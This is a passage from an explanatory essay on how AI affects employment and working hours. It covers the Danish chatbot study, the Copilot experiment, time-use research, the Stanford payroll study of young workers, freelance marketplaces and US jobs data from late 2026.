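In Bessen's model, employment rises whenever ε is above 1. In this model, people lose jobs even when ε is 2, because AI can do the additional work too. Firms grow from 250 positions to 312, but AI fills over a third of them. At an ε of 8, the effect on people's jobs is too small to distinguish from zero. Unemployment would rise by 23.7 points without growth in positions, so demand prevents most of the harm.

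In the model, unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points if AI costs as much as a person, compared with 4.1 if AI is cheaper. This is because firms have less reason to expand when AI is expensive, and AI still fills many of the openings. AI applies to five firms in each period, while a person typically applies to one, but limiting AI to one application as well changes the result very little.

These numbers come from simple rules and invented parameters, and Fofanah says they describe a mechanism, not a real market. The simulation starts with only 200 positions for 300 people and tests no elasticity below 1. It also keeps wages fixed, so people can't keep a job by accepting lower pay. In a real labour market, some of the loss would probably take the form of lower wages instead of unemployment.

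## Where the saved time goes

When AI speeds up the work of people who keep their jobs, they can go home earlier, work more slowly or do more work. The extra work can come from customers, who order more because the service has become cheaper, as the Jevons argument predicts. It can also come from within the workplace, where new tasks, further drafts, more meetings and higher standards may fill the hours.

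Suppose the contract firm halves the time a review takes but keeps its fee at $300, and clients still send 120 contracts a week. The partners then ask for a written summary of every contract, a second draft of every amendment and a weekly meeting about the AI's mistakes. The ten reviewers are soon working 360 hours a week again. No client has paid less or ordered more, so the price elasticity of demand does not explain the extra work. The summaries may be useful, unlike the stretched-out work in Parkinson's law, but no client has had to decide whether they are worth paying for.

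AI saves most users a modest amount of time. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro-area countries, in which 52 per cent of workers used AI on the job and the median user saved three hours a week. According to the same research, quoted by Human Progress, this is 7.7 per cent of median working time, and a few people save far more. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31 per cent of recent users said that AI had saved them one to two hours, and a quarter said less than one. The FRED Blog reports that AI saved 2.2 per cent of American work hours in mid-2026, up from 1.6 per cent in 2024.

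### The Danish study

The best evidence on what happens to the saved time comes from Denmark, where the national statistics office can link people's survey answers to official records of their pay, hours and occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most likely to matter early, including accountants, lawyers, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces answered. The records run to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

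Chatbot users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working hours on average, ranging from 0.7 per cent for teachers to 6.1 per cent for marketing staff. Of those who saved any time, 85 per cent moved some of it to other tasks and 29 per cent spent more time on the same task. Only 7 per cent took more breaks and 6 per cent more leisure. These are shares of people, not of hours, and respondents could give several answers. Fortune (2025), reporting on an earlier version of the study, wrote that workers put over 80 per cent of their saved time into other tasks, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports. Humlum told the magazine that what matters is whether the task that fills the saved time is productive.

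In workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 8 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with about 17 per cent where employers encouraged chatbots, bought them or trained staff to use them. About 35 per cent of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the AI's output or making sure that people used it ethically and legally, and another 26 per cent involved building AI into the firm's routines. If users counted only the time they saved on the original task, their 3 per cent time saving leaves out this work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported additional work, mostly because their students were using chatbots.

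Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether chatbots had changed pay or hours using a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time instead of how they differ at one moment. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users in the same occupation. But the gap existed before ChatGPT came out and didn't widen afterwards, so chatbots can't explain it.

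The estimated effects on users' earnings, hourly wages and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no detectable change in earnings either. If users had turned their whole 3 per cent saving into a shorter working week, the records would probably have shown it, but they would not show whether someone finished early and relaxed for the rest of the afternoon.

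Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at similar rates to other workplaces. The employment share of workers aged 22 to 25 in these occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent, between October 2022 and December 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the largest additional fall consistent with the data is a third of a point. About 43 per cent of workplaces encouraged them, so adoption could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the fall. Employers might still have hired fewer young people because they expected AI to do the work later, and the comparison would miss this if adopters and non-adopters cut hiring equally.

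The study's comparison of chatbot users with non-users can't detect an effect that is the same for both groups. If chatbots made contract reviews cheaper and pushed down every reviewer's pay, the pay gap between them wouldn't change. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because 97.7 per cent of users and 99.5 per cent of non-users said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

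Chatbot users changed occupations more often. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danes who were employed throughout, and they tended to move to better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. Saved time could have helped them learn the new job, but people often change occupation for higher pay anyway, and newcomers may find chatbots more useful than experienced staff do.

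Data that end in 2024 are weak evidence about the effects of AI agents. A worker using a chatbot usually decides what to do next, so the saved time naturally goes into other work. When an agent reviews forty contracts, the employer faces a clearer choice between finding other work for the human reviewers and employing fewer of them. Employers in 2024 were also still paying for training and oversight, and some may cut workers' hours once those expenses end.

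### Longer days at one American firm

Surveys can show that people moved time to other tasks, but not how it happened. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, observed the shift at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* reprints their account from the Harvard Business Review. Between April and December 2025 they watched staff in person two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 long interviews with engineers, designers, researchers and others. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

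Ranganathan and Ye found that work grew in three ways. First, people took on tasks that others used to do. Product managers and designers began to write code, and the engineers then had to review it, coach the people who wrote it and finish what they left incomplete. Like workslop, this moved some of the work to colleagues. Second, work spread into breaks, because people sent prompts over lunch, during meetings or just before leaving their desks. Third, people kept several tasks going at once, for example by writing code by hand while an AI wrote an alternative version, and had to keep switching between them.

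Workers mostly did this by choice and often enjoyed it. Ye told Counts in an interview for Berkeley's business school that people described momentum and new abilities when talking about particular moments with AI, but sometimes felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on their work as a whole. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recognised this from his own work and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

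The study shows how saved time can disappear without an order from a manager or a customer, but not how often this happens. It covers one technology company, where people were probably unusually keen on AI, and the researchers describe it as work in progress. Their article gives no figures for hours or output and has no comparison group, so staff may also have been busier in 2025 for other reasons. The results are compatible with the Danish ones, because a prompt sent over lunch doesn't appear in official records of working hours. Ranganathan and Ye suggest that firms agree on pauses before big decisions, hold back non-urgent messages and protect time for talking to colleagues, but they haven't reported whether any of this works.

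### Email, meetings and documents

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured time use from software logs rather than workers' own estimates. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave a randomly chosen half of 7,137 office workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. The comparison between the two groups lasted six months.

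Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours, but that average includes people who hardly used it. The researchers estimate that those who used it in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31 per cent. These regular users replied to about as many email conversations as before. They also gained nearly four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email, though the logs don't show what they did in that time.

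Meetings took as long as before, even though people used Copilot most often in the meeting program. Workers may have finished documents 5 to 25 per cent faster, with the clearest gains on documents that several people wrote together, but they didn't produce more of them. Dillon and colleagues think coordination explains the difference. Workers can change how they handle their own inboxes, but an hour-long meeting still takes an hour even if one of the eight attendees could have read a summary instead. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. The results were similar in teams where more people had it, although even in those teams the average share was only 37 per cent.

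About 0.8 of the 3.6 hours that regular users saved on email came from outside their normal working hours, so nearly a quarter of the saving may have become free time, unless they did other work then. The experiment didn't measure total working hours or the value of what people produced. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, ran the experiment, and three of the four researchers work there. The tool was also new and much weaker than those available in 2026, so people may now save time in meetings too. Still, because the experiment assigned people at random, it is the strongest evidence that an AI assistant changes how people spend their week.

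### Working hours and exposure to AI

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI has made the working week longer. The study used the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did on the previous day, and left out the technology sector. It compared occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI with those at the 25th. From 2022 to 2023, weekly work in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 hours relative to the others, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours.

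An extra 3.75 hours a week seems too large to be an effect of ChatGPT, since the average person in the survey worked only 35.2 hours. AI assisted about 4.1 per cent of American work hours in 2024, according to The FRED Blog, and less in 2023. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not who used it, and the survey interviews different people each year, so anything else that lengthened office workers' days in 2023 could produce the same pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard, who knew which workers used chatbots, found no change in hours.

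Jiang and colleagues' results for the whole period from 2004 to 2023 are more plausible. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI worked 2.25 hours a week longer, but the difference was about half that when the researchers compared each occupation with itself over time. The extra work mostly replaced socialising, relaxing and travelling, while screen time stayed about the same. Hours rose most where AI seemed likely to complement workers, which the researchers compare to Jevons's argument about coal.

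### Why saved time rarely becomes leisure

People who are paid by the hour lose income if they go home early. If AI also raises their hourly pay, they might work more or less. Suppose someone's pay rises from $50 to $75 an hour. They can now afford more time off (the income effect), but taking a four-hour afternoon off costs them $300 in lost pay instead of $200, which gives them a reason to work more (the substitution effect). In Denmark, chatbots hadn't raised pay by the end of 2024, so users had no extra income to spend on time off.

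Salaried workers don't lose pay by finishing early, but they usually can't choose their hours. Employers often prefer a few people on long hours to many on short ones, because some costs per employee don't depend on hours worked. If insurance, training, software and a desk cost $400 a week, a person paid $50 an hour costs $60 an hour in a 40-hour week and $70 an hour in a 20-hour week. A firm with less work to do can therefore save more by cutting staff than by shortening everyone's week.

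Employers can also raise the workload when they see people finishing sooner. Ye told Counts that extra effort can become the standard everyone has to meet. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide how much time AI saves them, and better monitoring makes hiding it harder. Among occupations that people could do remotely, those more exposed to AI monitoring tools had a larger rise in hours when many people began working from home in 2020. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI exposure lengthened the working week most where a few employers dominated local hiring, since workers there can't easily leave for a job with better hours. The effect was also larger in highly competitive industries, where customers may get most of the gain through lower prices or better service.

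Even without pressure from managers, colleagues may use the saved time to compete with each other. Suppose AI saves two reviewers five hours a week each, and both want the same promotion. Each values the free time at $100 and the promotion at $400. If both go home early, each gets the free time and an even chance of promotion, worth $300 in total. If only one stays, that reviewer gets the promotion, worth $400, and the other gets only the free time, worth $100. If both stay, each gets only the even chance of promotion, worth $200. Each is better off staying whatever the other does, so both stay, although both would prefer that both went home. An agreement to go home early would solve this, but only if both kept to it.

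### Keynes's forecast and household appliances

Keynes, who thought Jevons's coal forecast exaggerated, predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might need to work only 15 hours a week. American output per person is now at least six times its 1930 level, so he was right about growth. But the average person in Jiang and colleagues' time diaries worked more than twice as long as he predicted, and 31 per cent reported a usual week of over 40 hours.

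Keynes recognised that people want some things only to get ahead of others, but he expected most people to turn to leisure once they had met their other needs. Instead, they wanted larger homes, more travel and new products, and higher wages meant they gave up more pay for each hour off. The gains from growth also went disproportionately to some people, so others couldn't have afforded a 15-hour week. Working time did fall in some ways, as people now spend more years in education and retirement, and a 1938 American law led to the 40-hour week by requiring higher pay for overtime. Because the law covered competing firms and colleagues alike, nobody had to cut their hours alone.

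AI saves far too little time to bring about the 15-hour week that Keynes forecast. Cutting a 40-hour week to 15 hours would require saving 62.5 per cent of working time and taking all of it as leisure. AI currently saves 2.2 per cent of American work hours, so the saving would have to grow about 28-fold.

Household appliances are a useful test of whether work can expand without a market, because families don't sell their housework. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, even though washing machines and vacuum cleaners had spread. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained this partly by rising standards, since families changed their clothes and washed them more often. Machines also shifted work to housewives from servants, commercial laundries and other family members.

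However, the economist Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that housework by all American women of prime working age, including those with jobs, fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 by 2005. Men's housework rose by 13 hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Women did less housework as more of them took paid jobs. Standards may rise to fill spare time, but they can stop rising when people have a better use for it, such as paid work. Office workers who save time with AI may not have a better use for it if their contract keeps them at work until five.

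AI may be saving time at home as well. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of internet browsing by Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), who expect household use to make up a substantial share of generative AI's economic impact. People in the study spent more time online, but the researchers couldn't see how they used their phones or what else they did at home, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about unpaid time as a whole.

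### When workers keep the time

The strongest evidence that workers sometimes keep the time comes from South Korea. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Recent users said that generative AI had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent. People who saved more time didn't report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the saving as leisure on the job, by doing the same work with less effort. Workers who saved more time were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output had not changed.

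The surveys asked different questions, which may be why this looks like the opposite of the Danish result. The Danes reported what they did with saved time, and some may not have wanted to admit taking longer breaks. The Koreans reported their hours and output, which people estimate badly, and errors in either would push the correlation towards zero. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which suggests some were still learning or had misunderstood the question. The share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. If active work took up four fifths of their time at work, turning the whole saving into leisure would have raised that share by about 3 points. So leisure on the job probably took less than half of the saving, unless some people also went home earlier.

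Suh and Oh suggest that workers keep the saved time because their employers set fixed amounts of output. This fits with the ratchet in workloads, since the easier day lasts only until the target goes up. Some of AI's benefits may therefore never show up as output, and employers who push for more work may be taking away something their staff value.

Trials of a shorter working week show that firms can turn saved time into leisure if they decide in advance to do it. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 employees cut hours without cutting pay and aimed to keep output the same. Average working time fell from 38 hours a week to 34, revenue held up, and 56 organisations continued afterwards. The organisations had volunteered and the trial had no control group, so others might do worse. The trial didn't test AI, and the organisations saved time mainly through changes such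 as shorter meetings.

AI could make a similar cut in hours possible. The median European user reports saving three hours a week, which is three quarters of the reduction in the British trial. However, half of users save less than that, and nearly half of workers don't use AI at all. A firm that gave everyone the same shorter week would have to shift work from employees who had saved no time to its heaviest AI users, or ask those employees to do the same work in less time.

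## What employment data show so far

Few employers have turned the time AI saves into shorter weeks, so the saving should eventually appear as more output or fewer staff. People cite the nearly four years of payroll records since ChatGPT's release both for and against the claim that cheaper office work creates jobs.

### What would count as evidence

If the Jevons argument holds for an occupation that adopts AI, the occupation's work should become cheaper, and its output should grow faster than its output per hour. Its employment should also grow compared with similar occupations that AI has affected less.

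In the earlier example of an industry with 100 contract reviewers, productivity doubles and the fee halves. If orders rise from 1,200 a week to 2,640, the industry needs 110 reviewers. If employment in other legal jobs grew by 3 per cent over the same period, cheaper reviews plausibly created about seven of the ten additional jobs.

A rise in the number of reviewers from 100 to 110 would be much less informative on its own. Companies might have signed 10 per cent more contracts because the economy grew, while AI saved the reviewers no time. Reviewers would benefit, but the rise would not show what happens once AI does save time.

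Comparing separate measures of output and productivity guards against this mistake because it shows whether AI made anyone faster. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for a whole office occupation since 2022, and good price data are even rarer, so the well-known cases are only partial tests.

### Radiologists

Optimists often cite radiologists, whom Hinton expected software to replace. In the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa reported in 2025 that American radiology residencies offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 per cent more than in 2024. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by a little over a third in that time, so pay grew slightly in real terms.

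These figures show that hospitals want more radiologists, but not that AI made their work cheaper. Rising pay and unfilled posts suggest that radiologists' time has become scarcer. An ageing population could explain this without a Jevons effect. The share of Americans aged 65 or over rose from 13 per cent in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2024, and older people need more scans. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether people of a given age have more scans than before, and whether the increase is largest for the kinds of scan that AI speeds up most.

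Hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is a better test. After the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 per cent more productive with X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans, according to Mousa. The number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008, far more than ageing can explain.

If American radiologists had the same productivity gains as those in Vancouver, their reading time per insured patient could have risen by 26 per cent (1.6 / 1.27) or fallen by 19 per cent (1.6 / 1.98), depending on the mix of scans. The rebound therefore looks large, but not clearly above 100 per cent. Scanners also improved in those years and insurers paid most of the bills, so demand may have risen for reasons other than the lower cost of reading a scan.

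### Software developers

AI has probably changed programming more than any other office work, yet software developers make up a growing share of American employment, according to the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, in September 2026. The newsletter also cites an estimate in The Economist that engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists have together gained about 730,000 jobs above trend in recent years.

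Software development is the best current candidate for a Jevons effect in an office job. Developers with AI agents can produce more code per hour, and demand for software could still grow a lot. But many of the new jobs exist because companies are spending heavily on building AI itself. Those companies would have hired engineers even if writing code had become no cheaper, and they might stop if investors lost interest. Nobody has good figures for the price of finished software, so it is hard to tell how many of the jobs come from cheaper code and how many from AI investment.

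The growth has also left out many beginners. In the first version of a Stanford payroll study, published in August 2025, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022.

### Translators and customer support

Noahpinion reports that about as many Americans worked as translators in 2026 as in 2022, although AI can now translate most ordinary text. If AI had doubled translators' hourly output while their total hours stayed the same, people would have to be buying twice as much professional translation, which implies an ε of about 1.

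However, a headcount doesn't show hours or pay. Many translators are freelancers, who can lose half their work and still call themselves translators. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarises research on online marketplaces, which found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent. People almost certainly read far more translated text than in 2022, but software has done most of the additional translation. Translation may therefore well show a Jevons effect in output but not in employment.

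The best-known case in customer support is IKEA. According to Trattner (2026), *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, the company introduced a customer-service bot in 2021, and by the summer of 2026 it handled nearly three quarters of the customers who used it. Instead of laying off its 8,500 call-centre staff, IKEA spent two years retraining them to take the difficult calls and to sell interior design over video.

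If every customer had started with the bot, enquiries would have had to rise about fourfold to keep all 8,500 people busy answering them. IKEA instead gave them something else to sell, which works only if customers want it. The staff kept their jobs because IKEA chose to keep them, and a company with nothing new to sell might have chosen differently. IKEA's promise not to lay people off also doesn't show how many it would have hired without the bot.

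### Online freelancers

Freelance marketplaces may react to AI sooner than other labour markets, because a client can stop ordering work without dismissing anyone. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with the work that clients advertise on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The table shows how some categories' share of all job posts changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

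| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Change in share of Upwork posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile development | 0.18 per cent | +2.27 |
| Video and animation | 1.02 per cent | +1.38 |
| Customer service and technical support | 6.52 per cent | +0.11 |
| Content writing | 14.45 per cent | −0.57 |
| Web development | 0.46 per cent | −1.98 |

Between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, Upwork posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall, which fits the idea that people now use AI for work they used to pay others to do. Web development fits less well, because it lost the most share although people rarely discuss it with ChatGPT. They may be building websites with coding agents instead, but then it is odd that mobile development, which takes similar skills, gained so much share.

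Chin and colleagues looked at 63 categories over a longer period, from early 2023 to late 2025. Simple substitution predicts that categories with heavy ChatGPT use lose share of demand and the others gain it. This held for 43 of the 63 categories. Guessing would have been right for about half, so the pattern is real but weak. Changes in share are also a poor measure of the amount of work, because if total posts fall, a category can gain share while its freelancers lose work.

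Job posts that mention AI had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Clients may pay more for freelancers who can use AI, or they may ask for AI on bigger projects. Staff at OpenAI and Upwork wrote the study, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates freelance work.

### Spending moved from freelancers to AI

Stevens had data on individual firms' spending, which studies of job posts lack. Ramp, where Stevens works, handles expenses for businesses and has records of their payments to seven freelance marketplaces and to OpenAI and Anthropic. Among firms that used the marketplaces in early 2022, the share of total spending that went to freelancers there fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The share spent on the two AI companies rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of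 the firms that had paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

Stevens estimated substitution by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had hardly used them. The heaviest users cut their freelance spending the most and increased their AI spending the most. They spent about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending, while the next-heaviest users spent 30 cents more.

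The 3-cent figure is not a reliable price for the same work done by AI, because the firms may have dropped some projects or given them to employees who use AI, and Stevens could not see the cost of those employees' time. The figure is also rough. Stevens estimates that the heaviest users' spending share rose by 0.8 points for AI and fell by 15 points for freelancers, which would give about 5 cents.

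Stevens's sample is also limited to firms that were already buying freelance work in early 2022. Freelance projects end, so some of these firms would have stopped buying anyway, and the heaviest users had the most room to reduce their spending. Their spending was unusually high in late 2021, before ChatGPT was released, which suggests that part of the drop was a return to normal.

Across the whole sample, AI's share of spending rose by more than five times as much as the freelancers' share fell, so AI spending can't mainly have replaced spending on freelancers. The rest of the money may have replaced other purchases or paid for work that nobody did before.

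### Young workers in the Canaries study

The most widely cited evidence that AI is reducing office jobs comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by how much language models could help with the tasks, and compare how employment in each group has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

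Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

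The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic data on whether people in an occupation mostly have Claude do tasks for them or mostly use it to help with their own work. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in those where people mostly use Claude as a helper. One would expect this pattern if AI substitutes for junior workers and complements senior ones.

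Jason Furman was a junior staff member at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and chaired it under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that AI could now do 95 per cent of his junior work, which was mostly short analyses, memos and drafts. He thinks it could not do his job as chair, because that was mostly meetings, briefings and testimony. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests why age matters so much in the payroll data. Juniors in many offices do work that they can finish at a computer and email to someone else.

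A 19 per cent gap among young workers is compatible with healthy national employment figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. If employment among these exposed young workers had grown by 10 per cent instead of falling by 11, total employment would be at most about 1.2 per cent higher (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21).

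### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Critics of the study have suggested other reasons why firms might hire fewer young office workers. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may also make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while adjusting for other differences.

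| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed minus least exposed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. This test is not conclusive, because it estimates sensitivity to interest rates from earlier rises that mainly affected goods-producing industries, and the 2022 rises may have affected office work differently. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations also barely changes the result.

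Over-hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points compared with the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, so some of the decline reversed the earlier rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap was back to its old level by November 2022, and that a simple correction should have stopped there. A critic could answer that firms that hired too many graduates in 2021 and have lost few of them since would need fewer new ones for years.

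Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the education adjustment is appropriate depends on why graduates are doing worse. If the pandemic damaged their education, the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI. If firms need fewer graduates because language models are best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates, 18 and 9 points, as a range.

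The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (confidence interval −5.5 to +1.1, where negative values mean exposed occupations did worse), compared with 13.2 points at the ADP firms. The ADP firms in the sample are larger than average, and the study covers only firms that survived throughout. The national survey has no data after 2024, so it can't yet show whether the gap has widened elsewhere.

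In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a 16 per cent decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. They explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that, with improved data, such estimates still show a decline but depend more on technical choices. The new main figure, 19 per cent, comes from a simpler method that doesn't depend on those choices, but it doesn't adjust for firm-wide changes or other factors. They describe their results as early indicators, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

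Even if AI caused the drop in beginners' employment, the study would not refute the Jevons argument, because it doesn't measure prices or output. Firms could be producing much more with the same experienced staff and fewer beginners. But the study is evidence against the version of the argument in which cheaper office work raises employment at all levels of experience.

### Studies that find no effect

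In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that his team did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasts this with a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

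McCrory found that unemployment was no worse among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among everyone else. He notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation on the official American list, and that people with more expertise get better results from it. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by mid-2027.

McCrory's result and the Stanford one could both be right. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never found work as an accountant doesn't count as an unemployed accountant. A graduate who takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed at all. If employers hired fewer beginners, his measure could therefore stay the same for some time, although large-scale layoffs would change it.

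Other evidence also points to small effects so far. According to Noahpinion, a 2026 study by Hartley and colleagues found that people in jobs exposed to AI worry more about losing them but have not lost them more often. In a Census Bureau survey, 44 per cent of firms using AI said it supplemented or enhanced work an employee already did. Ten per cent said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent said it did something nobody had done before. Most reported no change in headcount, and more reported a rise than a fall. But the survey counts a small firm that hired one person the same as a large one that dismissed a thousand.

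Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says the evidence is inconclusive and that it is premature to claim AI has harmed particular groups. The cause of the young workers' problems does seem uncertain, but the gap in hiring at the ADP firms is hard to doubt.

### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing occupations, but the results conflict. According to Noahpinion, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found that American firms tend to hire more people when they adopt more AI, including at entry level. This may be because growing firms buy more of everything, including AI.

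*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by researchers at Denmark's central bank, tracked the monthly payrolls of firms that first used AI in 2023. It measured how far these firms and others fell behind their own earlier trends. Adopters had fallen 6 per cent further behind than other firms after two years, and 11 per cent further by late 2025.

The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. At the firms that adopted AI, employment was 25 per cent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in other occupations. Small firms that try new technology early are often growing fast, and fast growth rarely lasts, so some would probably have fallen below their own trend even without AI. That explains less well why the shortfall was larger in AI-exposed occupations.

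Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference in hiring, but their Danish data ended a year earlier. Neither study found an effect on wages. ProMarket notes that collective agreements cover about 82 per cent of Danish workers, so employers there may find it easier to stop hiring than to cut wages.

Bonin and colleagues think AI's effect on jobs is too small to show up in total Danish employment. Industries with a lot of AI-exposed work lost jobs, but firms' adoption of AI accounts for only about a quarter of those losses.

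### American jobs in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The monthly estimate has a margin of error of over 100,000, so a loss of 6,000 means only that employment barely changed.

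US unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November even though the economy lost jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes this to a fall in the labour force of about 178,000 in the month and a million over the year. Economists disagreed about what it meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a market with little hiring and few dismissals. Such a market is hardest on people looking for their first job.

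These figures are far from the 10 to 20 per cent unemployment that Amodei warned of, though the five-year period in his warning has three and a half years left. They also don't look like a boom in office work. Leisure and hospitality had the largest reported loss, at 31,000 jobs, and health care had the largest gain, at 17,000. AI is very unlikely to have caused either. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average worker's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier.

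The Economist, as quoted by Noahpinion, estimates that AI has created about a million jobs in the United States, against roughly 200,000 layoffs that it attributes to AI since mid-2023. But many of the new jobs are in building data centres. Five industries central to that work, including electrical contracting, have gained about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than broader trends would suggest. These construction jobs exist because companies are investing in AI, whether or not office work gets cheaper.

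### Why losses may appear before new jobs

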